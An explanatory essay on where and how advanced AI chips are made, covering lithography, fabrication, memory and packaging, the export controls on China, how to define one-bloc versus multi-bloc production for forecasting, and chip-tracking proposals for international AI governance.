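# Will advanced AI chip production stay spread across many countries or come under one bloc?

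## How advanced AI chips are made and where

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models in data centres, together with the fast memory that feeds it. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. No country makes such a chip alone. Typically an American firm designs the chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and South Korean memory is placed beside it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* counts 274 companies across North America, Europe and Asia in a simplified map of the chain. China, which cannot buy the best of these machines, is trying to carry out every step at home. Forecasters disagree about whether production will stay with the present countries, split into two chains or come under one power's control, and much of the disagreement is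 about particular steps in making a chip.

### Design

An AI chip begins as a design file. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip teams at Google and Amazon produce these designs without owning a chip factory. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Nvidia's 2025 revenue at $205.7 billion, or 57% of the combined revenue of the ten largest design firms. American companies earned more than 90% of that combined revenue. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in promoting Taiwan, but the figures come from market researchers such as TrendForce. Counting only the ten largest firms also overstates the American share. Across all chip design in 2024, it was about 69%, compared with 17% for Taiwan and 12% for China.

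A large AI processor has tens of billions of transistors or more, far too many to place by hand. Designers therefore depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software and license ready-made circuit blocks, called core IP. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that American firms hold 96% of the EDA market and 52% of the core IP market, and that Arm, a British company under Japanese ownership, holds another 43% of core IP. Few parts of the chip supply chain are as concentrated, but these shares overstate the firms' control because, as the same analysis points out, software and IP are easier to transfer than machines.

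### Wafers, chemicals and lithography

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco lead the wafer market, alongside Taiwan's GlobalWafers. The chip factory, or "fab", coats each wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts wherever light hits it. According to Tung, four Japanese firms (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) supply about three-quarters of high-end photoresist and nearly all of the type used in the most advanced machines.

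Lithography, the printing of the circuit pattern with light, comes next. How fine a pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from a textbook rule:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

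Immersion DUV machines send 193 nm deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, which raises the NA to 1.35. The rule then gives a limit of about 36 nm. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip has a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm, so one exposure cannot draw it. Chipmakers instead print in several passes, exposing one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps. Two passes roughly halve the spacing. Every pass adds coating, etching and measuring, and each pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the last, so costs rise and more chips fail.

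EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. With an NA of 0.33, the same rule gives about 10 nm in one exposure. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine is quite different from earlier ones, and the light travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors. A laser makes the light by striking 50,000 droplets of tin every second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, which traces more than twenty years of work from concept to commercial use. The Dutch company ASML shipped sample machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung were not using EUV to produce the most advanced chips until 2019. ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines. It depends on the German firms Zeiss, for optics, and Trumpf, for lasers, and on the American light-source maker Cymer, which it bought in 2013. Older kinds of lithography have two other established suppliers, Nikon and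 Canon of Japan.

People sort chips by node, a generation of chipmaking process with a name in nanometres. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips, but nothing on a "3 nm" chip has to measure 3 nm. The OECD's *The chip landscape* notes that below about 14 nm, the names reflect changes of architecture and marketing decisions rather than physical dimensions. The node still indicates whether a fab needs EUV, which the OECD says is required at 5 nm and below. AI chips fall in that range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell on TSMC's 4 nm-class processes, Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU on 3 nm.

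### Etching, deposition and inspection

Once the pattern is on the wafer, etching machines cut it into the layer beneath. Deposition machines add new films, some only a few atoms thick, polishing flattens the surface, and inspection tools check for defects. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers. The leading makers of these machines are the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Tung attributes 43.7% of the ten largest toolmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to American companies, 27.7% to Dutch ones and 24.1% to Japanese ones. China's Naura had the remaining 4.4%, after growing 42% in a single quarter.

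China has moved fastest in etching, deposition and polishing. Its toolmakers made notable gains in these steps between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank behind the observatory, thinks foreign restrictions helped because Chinese fabs that cannot buy tools abroad have more reason to buy from domestic suppliers and help them improve their tools.

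### Fabrication and yield

Foundries run the whole loop at volume, making chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6%, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had 5%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, expects TSMC to reach only 44% this year, but that is a share of IDC's broader "Foundry 2.0" market, which also includes packaging firms and companies such as Intel that make their own chips. The 75% figure is the better guide for AI chips, though it probably still understates TSMC's position because it also covers many older and simpler chips. TSMC does not have a complete monopoly. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before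 TSMC's first 2 nm device.

These companies differ more in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, than in their ability to make one working chip. In the simplest textbook model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of random defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² phone chip yields about 90%, while an 8 cm² AI processor, close to the largest chip a machine can print in one exposure, yields about 45%. If the defect rate doubles, the phone chip's yield falls to about 82% and the AI processor's to about 20%. Actual results are better because makers salvage many flawed chips by switching off the broken parts, but a fab with respectable yields on phone chips can still have poor yields on AI chips.

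Each country's share of advanced chipmaking capacity depends heavily on which chips count as advanced. For logic chips below 20 nm, the OECD found that Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million (all in 8-inch equivalents). China is a serious producer by that measure, but it has a very small share at 2 to 6 nm, the range in which AI chips now fall. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) projects that China's share in that range will be 1% in 2029, compared with 61% for Taiwan and 16% for the United States. ITRI assumes that companies will finish their announced plants on schedule, but Tung, who reproduces the projections, warns that Intel and Samsung have already adjusted their plans.

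### Memory, packaging and servers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a fast processor spends waiting for data. It stacks memory chips on top of one another, links them with thousands of vertical connections, and sits right beside the processor. Three companies earn nearly all HBM revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix had 50% and Samsung 33%, while America's Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the shares exceed 100% through rounding). The Chinese memory maker CXMT had risen to 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory that HBM stacks, but it is not listed in the HBM ranking.

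HBM also accounts for most of the spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share for the processor die, the piece of silicon that the lithography is used to make, stayed near 13 or 14%.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's CoWoS process (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes this layer as allowing dense, short connections that conventional packaging cannot match. TSMC runs the CoWoS process used for leading AI chips, so China's share of the general packaging market is a poor guide to its role in AI chips. Chinese firms earned 28.5% of the revenue of the ten largest independent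 packaging companies in 2024. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, alongside 165,000 wafers at 3 nm.

The last step is to build the chips into servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, combines 72 of its GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in one rack, with networking, power supplies and liquid cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this assembly, in several countries. The work is demanding, but a company can set up a new server plant far faster than a new fab, and no single supplier could dictate terms to the others at this stage.

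### The map, and what it hides

The table gives each economy's percentage share of the main steps. The 2022 rows are Boston Consulting Group estimates that Tung reprints. The 2 to 6 nm row is ITRI's projection and the HBM row is Counterpoint Research's. Shares of fabrication and packaging are based on where the plants are, and all other shares are based on where the companies are headquartered.

| Step | US | EU | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | China | Others |
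|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and core IP, 2022 | 68 | 25 | <1 | <1 | 3 | <1 | 3 |
| Design of logic chips, 2022 | 65 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Chipmaking machines, 2022 | 47 | 18 | 25 | 3 | <1 | 3 | 2 |
| Materials, 2022 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Fabrication, all nodes, 2022 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 7 |
| Fabrication, 2–6 nm, 2029 (projected) | 16 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 61 | 1 | 0 |
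| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packaging and testing, all kinds, 2022 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 28 | 30 | 20 |

Averages like these don't show which steps in the supply chain have the fewest suppliers. The EU's 18% share of chipmaking machines includes every EUV machine in the world, and Japan's 12% share of materials includes nearly all EUV photoresist. Headquarters locations can also be misleading. Micron is American, but it treats Taiwan as a core base for its HBM.

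A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can stop production elsewhere. Because the steps run in series, the scarcest one limits total output. From late 2024 into early 2025, for example, a shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity held back AI chip production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names logic wafers, packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks, with supply of all three tight since 2023. Money and about a year of building could ease those shortages. Losing access to EUV machines would be harder to fix, because only one company sells them.

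How quickly a cut-off affects chip production depends on what is cut off. A fab uses up photoresist continuously and would stop once its stock ran out. A lithography machine can run for years if someone can maintain it, so a ban on new machines limits the growth of a country's production capacity long before it shuts down existing fabs. Chinese buyers, who understand this, spent €8.92 billion on ASML equipment in 2024, Nikkei Asia reported, and accounted for 41% of the company's system sales.

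### What China makes, and the controls that shaped it

China makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV. SMIC prints them in several passes on imported immersion DUV machines acquired before the controls tightened, and Huawei is the main customer. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system compensates for weaker chips by linking 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. China's own lithography machines are much less advanced. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's longest-established maker, has tools that can make 90 nm chips, and an executive at one toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that a customer's machine still did not work properly after a year.

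Export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and know-how abroad, account for much of this. They came in stages:

- 2019: ASML was about to ship China's first EUV machine, to SMIC. The Dutch government withheld the licence under American pressure.
- 2020: In December the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, so that suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology.
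- 2021–2022: A CSET report of January 2021 called China's weakness in tools, software and materials "a policy opportunity". By August 2022 Washington was considering a factory-by-factory ban on equipment for Chinese fabs at 14 nm and below, as The Diplomat (2022) reported.
- October 2022: The United States required licences for selling China advanced AI chips, and for selling tools to Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below or advanced memory. It also barred Americans from supporting such fabs without permission.
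- 2023: Japan (in July) and the Netherlands (in September) began to license exports of advanced chipmaking tools, including the newer immersion DUV machines. In October Washington closed a gap through which Nvidia had been selling slightly weakened chips to China.
- 2024: The Dutch government partly revoked an ASML export licence in January, and in September it extended its licensing to two older immersion models. In December the United States added HBM and more types of tools to its list.
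- 2025: Policy on finished chips swung back and forth. Washington required a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April and said in July that it would grant such licences. The tool controls stayed in place.

The gaps in export controls matter as much as the rules. Chinese fabs had years to stock up on immersion lithography machines, and each supplier country wrote its own control list on its own schedule. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that supplier countries differ substantially in their ability to apply export controls. It recommends countrywide bans where existing ones cover only particular Chinese fabs or firms.

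### Why it matters for AI

Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of these chips or more, running together for weeks or months, and then need more chips to run the finished model for users. Better algorithms let developers do more with a given supply of chips but have not removed the need for them. A laboratory or government without enough chips can still adapt models that others release, but it cannot train a rival to the best ones and may not be able to check their makers' claims. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes this last point about universities, and it also applies to most countries.

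Whoever controls chip production therefore has a say in who can build advanced AI and on what conditions. Some researchers think this control could be used to make AI safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. It favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. It adds that export controls make verification easier, since fewer governments then hold large amounts of computing power and fewer have to agree. If China had a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors would need Beijing's permission too to count new chips as they left the factory.

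## What would count as one bloc, several blocs or a world-wide capability

Suppose forecasters are asked whether, in 2035, the ability to make advanced AI chips will be spread across the world or available only to one bloc such as China. Some will consider whether China gains the ability, and others whether one bloc has it and nobody else does. China gains it by building a complete chain, meaning that it can do every necessary step at volume without an outsider's consent. For China alone to have it, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASML would also have to stop producing. If they kept producing, a complete Chinese chain would leave production less concentrated than it is today.

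The present is also hard to classify because companies in allied countries make nearly all leading AI chips. The ability to make them is already widespread if those countries count as separate producers, but exclusive to one bloc if they count together. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about late 2026 and still give opposite answers.

Three tests remove most of the ambiguity. Location is how many countries the production steps take place in. Self-sufficiency is whether a group of countries could still make the chips if outsiders refused to supply it. Joint decision is whether the group's governments decide together who may buy the chips.

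### Location

Production is widely spread by location. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) places the companies with the most control over the supply chain in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Germany also belongs on the list for its optics and lasers. Governments are paying to spread production further. In *Chips Supply Chain*, Merle (2024) calls this localization and cites American and European subsidies for new plants, along with Japan's backing for the start-up chipmaker Rapidus and for a joint venture with TSMC.

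The count depends on whether production is credited to the country where a plant is located or to the country where its owner is based. Merle reports that China's share of production capacity rose from 10% in 2016 to around 20% in 2024, but that foreign-invested companies such as Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC accounted for half of it. A TSMC plant in Arizona adds to America's share by location and to Taiwan's by ownership.

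The location of production also doesn't show how much countries depend on each other. If six countries each do one step that the others can't, production is spread over six countries, but any one of them can stop it.

### Self-sufficiency

China counts as a producer by location, but it does much worse on self-sufficiency. SMIC depends on imported ASML machines and pushes them beyond their intended use, often with low and inconsistent yields, according to the journal American Affairs.

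Official self-sufficiency percentages usually compare domestic output with domestic demand, so they don't show whether a country can make chips without foreign suppliers. Beijing's Made in China 2025 programme aimed for 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, and Merle put the actual rate at about 20% in 2024. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a forecast of 66% for advanced nodes by 2035. If China reached 66%, or even 100%, using Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresist, foreign suppliers could still halt production.

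Chinese policy has moved towards the stricter aim. The self-sufficiency target now covers the whole supply chain rather than fabrication alone (Oxford Economics, *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream*, 2025). The electronics manufacturing plan for 2026 to 2030 gives top priority to "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" (People's Daily Online, *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, 2026).

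The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects crowd forecasts for the American research organisation RAND, has a stricter standard than a complete domestic chain. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, defines "indigenization" as a domestic ability to build the equipment for high-end logic and memory chips, sufficient to meet 100% of China's advanced AI needs. A country could do every step at home and still make too few chips to meet this standard. Dang also describes varying levels of indigenization, so a country can partly meet it.

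In 2024 the initiative asked forecasters about two achievements well short of 100%. The first was whether a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion DUV machine capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026. The second was whether one would produce or sell an EUV machine capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030. Either would show that China could build one kind of machine, but not that it could make the other machines, the materials and the memory.

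Dang lists several routes to indigenization: developing equipment at home, partnering with foreign companies that face no restrictions, hiring engineers from abroad, copying foreign machines, and resorting to theft or front companies. They don't all lead to self-sufficiency. A foreign partner could raise Chinese output quickly, but if the fabs still needed that partner's parts, its government could cut them off.

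What counts as a capability also depends on how far along a lithography machine must be. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses large-scale commercial chipmaking as its threshold, because a machine can produce usable light, or even a few working chips, long before it is useful to a fab. According to the group, ASML's own EUV tools could have been called "pre-commercial" for thirteen years. A forecast of "Chinese EUV by 2030" could therefore be correct for a prototype but more than a decade too early for commercial production.

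### Joint decision

A group passes the joint-decision test if a buyer whom one member refuses cannot simply go to another. In late 2026 the allied countries pass it for EUV machines. For much other equipment they either fail it or have jointly decided to sell, and a Chinese buyer can get the equipment either way. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the Netherlands had denied China EUV machines while toolmakers went on supplying "vast quantities" of highly capable equipment that no rule classed as advanced.

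Production can be spread across several countries and still be under one bloc's control. The EUV machine has Dutch, German and American suppliers, but a Chinese buyer gets the same refusal in all three countries. Production could also be highly concentrated without any bloc restricting access, for example if every advanced fab were in Taiwan and Taiwan sold to anyone who paid.

Belfield describes the US export controls as largely unilateral at first, with other countries joining because they shared concerns about Chinese capabilities and because they were allied with Washington. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* describes the United States working with the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to restrict sales of chips and tools.

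"Deciding together" can mean that one government decides and the rest go along. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the end user's parent company is American. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the risk of diversion as the reason. A chip made in Taiwan with South Korean memory may therefore need American permission to reach a Malaysian data centre. The producers are in effect deciding together, but the arrangement rests on American leverage and could weaken if the others came to resent it. Washington's Pax Silica partnership suggests that other countries are willing to cooperate, though its dispute with the Dutch government over tool sales suggests there are limits.

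### A worked example

The grid below applies the self-sufficiency test to chips at 5 nm and below. "Yes" means companies based in that country or group could cover the step at volume, "Part" means they could supply a component or a limited share, and "No" means they supply little or nothing. The East Asian partners are Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

| Step | United States | European Union | East Asian partners | China |
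|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| Chip design | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Wafers and photoresist | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| EUV machines | Part | Part | No | No |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| Fabrication | Yes | Part | Yes | Part |
| HBM | Part | No | Yes | Part |
| Advanced packaging | Part | No | Yes | Part |

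A grouping has a complete chain if, in every row, at least one member has a "Yes". For EUV machines, the grouping must include both the United States and the EU, because ASML's machines need an American light source and European optics.

The United States, the EU, the East Asian partners and China can form fifteen groupings, counting each player alone. Only two of these have a complete chain. One is the first three players together, and the other is all four. A grouping without the United States lacks most design software and the EUV light source, one without the EU lacks ASML, and one without the East Asian partners doesn't have enough photoresist, HBM and advanced packaging. China is the only player whose absence would not break the chain, though the others would have to replace its materials.

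Some of the marks are debatable. Micron makes HBM, and Tokyo Electron makes many of the machines in the fifth row, so one could raise either "Part" to a "Yes". Neither change would add a third grouping. Other assumptions matter more:

- **Volume.** Without South Korea, the remaining partners would still have Micron and therefore about a fifth of today's HBM. Whether that is a complete chain depends on how many chips the forecaster requires.
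- **Time.** American and East Asian fabs already own EUV machines and could go on using them for years after a cut-off, if someone serviced them.
- **Node.** At 7 nm a fab can manage with immersion DUV, which Japan's Nikon also sells. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) relays a forecast by the bank UBS that China could make immersion machines in volume within that period but is unlikely to develop EUV within a decade. A question about 7 nm could therefore resolve years before one about 5 nm.

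A forecaster must also choose whether "advanced" means a fixed node or whatever node is leading at the time. A Chinese 5 nm supply chain in 2035 would meet the fixed standard, but its chips might be several generations behind those that leading AI developers were using.

### The possible outcomes

The tests lead to five outcomes. If a single country has the world's only complete chain, the last row of the table applies. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether China has a complete chain and whether the allied governments decide together.

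| Outcome | Does China have a complete chain? | How do the allies decide? | What can a refused buyer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One allied bloc | No | Together | Make do with older chips, or evade the rules |
| Allies apart | No | Separately | Try another ally, where two supply the same thing |
| Two blocs | Yes | Together | Turn to the other bloc |
| China and separate allies | Yes | Separately | Turn to China or try another ally |
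| Sole producer | Only if China is that producer | Does not matter | Accept that country's terms |

These outcomes don't overlap and together cover every case, so a forecaster's probabilities for them should add up to 100%. If a war stopped advanced production everywhere, the result would fall in one of the first two rows, since China would have no complete chain. A world-wide capability in the strict sense, with many regions each able to make the chips unaided, would fall under "China and separate allies" if China were one of those regions. Nothing close to this exists today. The sole producer could be China if the allied industry collapsed, or the United States if it brought every production step home and the other countries lost theirs.

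Late 2026 is near the boundary between the first two rows. China has no complete chain, and the allies are united on EUV but not on everything else. To put the year in one row, a forecaster would need a rule such as "the allies decide together if none of them licenses a listed tool for a buyer that another ally has refused." The answer would then depend largely on which tools are listed.

If the allies acted separately, buyers would find chips easier to get where two allies sell substitutes, as the United States and Japan do with etching machines. But access could become harder where only one ally supplies a step, because each government could hold up production for its own reasons.

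A shift from one outcome to another may be slow and hard to date. Merle, writing for ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, expects "gradual bifurcation", a slow and porous separation into one chain under American control and another under Chinese control. Both governments want to depend less on the other, but commercial interests work against the separation. In 2023 China bought more than half of the world's chips, Qualcomm made about two-thirds of its sales there, and Nvidia still earned over a fifth of its revenue there. Chinese firms needed foreign tools and materials at every stage. Some companies worked across the divide, as when the Chinese packaging firm TongFu Microelectronics partnered with the American designer AMD in Southeast Asia.

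Part of Merle's account is out of date. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's outlook for its fiscal fourth quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. Merle called Southeast Asia a neutral hub, but four of the five countries newly subject to American chip licensing are in that region. Trade in AI chips has separated faster than Merle expected, while China's dependence on foreign tools has changed much less. Merle also treats the "US-controlled" chain as one unit, which assumes that the allies decide jointly.

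### Making, buying and renting

A country can have advanced AI chips without being able to make any. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import them in large numbers. A company can also rent computing power without owning chips, for instance from a data centre abroad. So "available to China" could mean that Chinese companies can make the chips, buy them or rent them, and each of these can change independently of the others.

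Renting computing power was a way round the US export controls on chips until November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on physical shipments. Under the rule, as Morrison Foerster explains, a data centre needs a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, whereas no government could take away a country's fabs that quickly by changing a regulation.

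Buying chips is more secure than renting them because the buyer keeps the chips. But Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation soon becomes uncompetitive with the next. A country that can buy chips but not make them therefore needs its suppliers' permission to keep buying, year after year.

A company can design chips without being able to make them. Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and MetaX all design AI processors in China but own no fabs, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The November rule also tightened the requirements for foundries and packaging companies that work on advanced chips for designers without American approval. Biren now uses domestic suppliers for both fabrication and packaging, but Chinese foundries may not have enough capacity for all the designers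 that need them.

News about Chinese chips often blurs these distinctions. According to Chen, when the Chinese AI company SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model on 17 November, more than ten domestic chipmakers had adapted their products to run it on the same day. This is good evidence that Chinese chips can run a finished model, but weak evidence that they can train the largest ones. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while running one takes only a few, according to figures in Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. The release also doesn't show how many chips Chinese fabs can make or whose machines they use to make them.

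### Why AI governance depends on the answer

Several proposals for international limits on AI rely on chips having few producers. Governments can count chips more easily than algorithms or researchers, if they know where the chips come from. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabs are necessary for AI chip production. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with the nuclear industry, where each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59. Belfield suggests that a basic registry of chip sales could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

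*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes such a system, in which inspectors would follow every chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to a controlled data centre. Members would by default refuse any transfer outside the system. Any fab that inspectors could not track would have to stop. In the worst case, governments could halt all new production, because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers. According to the paper, nobody could run a secret fab for leading AI chips today because the facilities are so large and complex.

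Barnett expects that new chips would become substantially harder to track if production spread, and classes this loss as difficult to reverse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise warn that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait. The two papers do not independently confirm each other, since Barnett is an author of both and all the authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the most advanced AI development. Still, it is hard to dispute that a few suppliers are easier to watch than many.

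Some proposals require chips with built-in meters or locks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that these would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. If UBS is right about Chinese EUV, that may be soon enough for chips at 5 nm and below, but it could be too late for 7 nm chips, which China might by then be making on its own machines.

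A complete Chinese chain would harm some proposals more than others. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted safety rules and monitoring. Because it relies on the threat of refusing chips, the plan works best with one allied bloc and loses its leverage over any country that can buy from China instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge together, with inspectors from each. That plan could survive in a world of two blocs if both supported it, but it would have more trouble if several allies acted independently. Even with a narrow supply chain, governments would also have to find the chips that companies had already bought, because a large hidden stock would be dangerous however well inspectors tracked new ones.

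The main objection is that the concentration that makes chips easy to monitor also lets a few governments decide what everyone else may build. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could be criticised, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty long has been, for unfairly dividing the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that may not. Ansari raises the same objection about chips that a foreign authority could switch off remotely. He draws on earlier work that distinguishes a "Compute South", poorly placed to shape AI development, from a "Compute Desert", with few prospects of influencing it through control of chips.

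In the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto over the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not have a seat. They suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

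This objection is partly about fairness, but it also bears on whether the proposals would work. A government that expects others to withhold chips has a reason to pay for its own supply, even at a high price. Belfield lists domestic chipmaking among the responses that a restrictive regime would encourage. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own development, while overly loose ones allow persistent evasion. Ansari also describes a proposal to require the consent of all or most of a group of governments before certain AI training could go ahead, so that no single country would control the decision. Nobody has yet put a detailed design for it into practice.

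## The case that no country can copy the whole supply chain soon

China has a strong reason to build a complete supply chain of its own and has spent heavily on it. Many analysts still expect it to fall short for years, and senior people in China's own chip industry give some of the same reasons. Oxford Economics judged in August 2025 that full self-sufficiency was unlikely any time soon because the most advanced tools and materials are so hard to make. In June 2026 Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, told the German broadcaster DW that China's chip ambitions faced a "brick wall" of technical limits and American sanctions.

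The argument would apply to any country that tried to work alone, including the United States. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history written for CSET, reports that the United States lost its last maker of lithography machines in 2001, when ASML bought it. But most of the evidence concerns China, because it is the only country now trying to build the whole chain.

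### Every step has to work at once

Making chips on a wafer takes about 190 types of machine, according to Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), from Chinese research institutes and equipment alliances, in *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*. A 28 nm logic line needs about 120 types and a 14 nm line about 140. Memory lines need a set that differs by about 30%, so a country that wants to make both AI processors and HBM has to master more types than either requires alone. A line can't run if even one necessary type is missing.

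China could make good progress on most tools and still lack a complete supply chain. Suppose each of 140 types of tool had a 99% chance of having an adequate Chinese version by some date, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them did would be 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24%. At 95% each, it would be below 0.1%. These are not forecasts, because the real chances are not independent. The same engineers and money help with many tools, and a government can concentrate its resources on the last few gaps.

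Average localization rates are a poor guide to whether China can copy the whole supply chain, because they could rise a long way while the domestic share of advanced lithography equipment stayed at zero. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and projects 39% for 2030. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure for 2025 is 35%, according to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). The two 2025 figures presumably differ because they count different things.

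The same difficulty recurs inside each machine. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only 15% of it in-house. China therefore has to reproduce ASML's supplier network as well as ASML itself. Ye and colleagues say that Chinese makers of components such as vacuum pumps, radio-frequency power supplies and seals still struggle to meet the accuracy and reliability that toolmakers and fabs demand.

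A country with a working EUV machine would still need nearly flawless masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), suitable photoresist, and instruments that can find defects a few nanometres across. VerWey lists the notable suppliers of all these things, and none is Chinese. The list describes the industry that grew up around ASML, so it doesn't rule out Chinese suppliers working privately on their own versions, but it shows how many specialised businesses they would have to replace.

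### Much of the skill is unwritten

A rival can take a chipmaking machine apart and copy its dimensions, but it is harder to learn why an engineer chose them or what to adjust when the machine drifts. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists this tacit knowledge, gained over years of work, separately from patents and designs. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also treats the two kinds of knowledge as different routes to catching up. Rivals can get written knowledge through reverse engineering and theft, but unwritten knowledge moves mainly with the people who have it.

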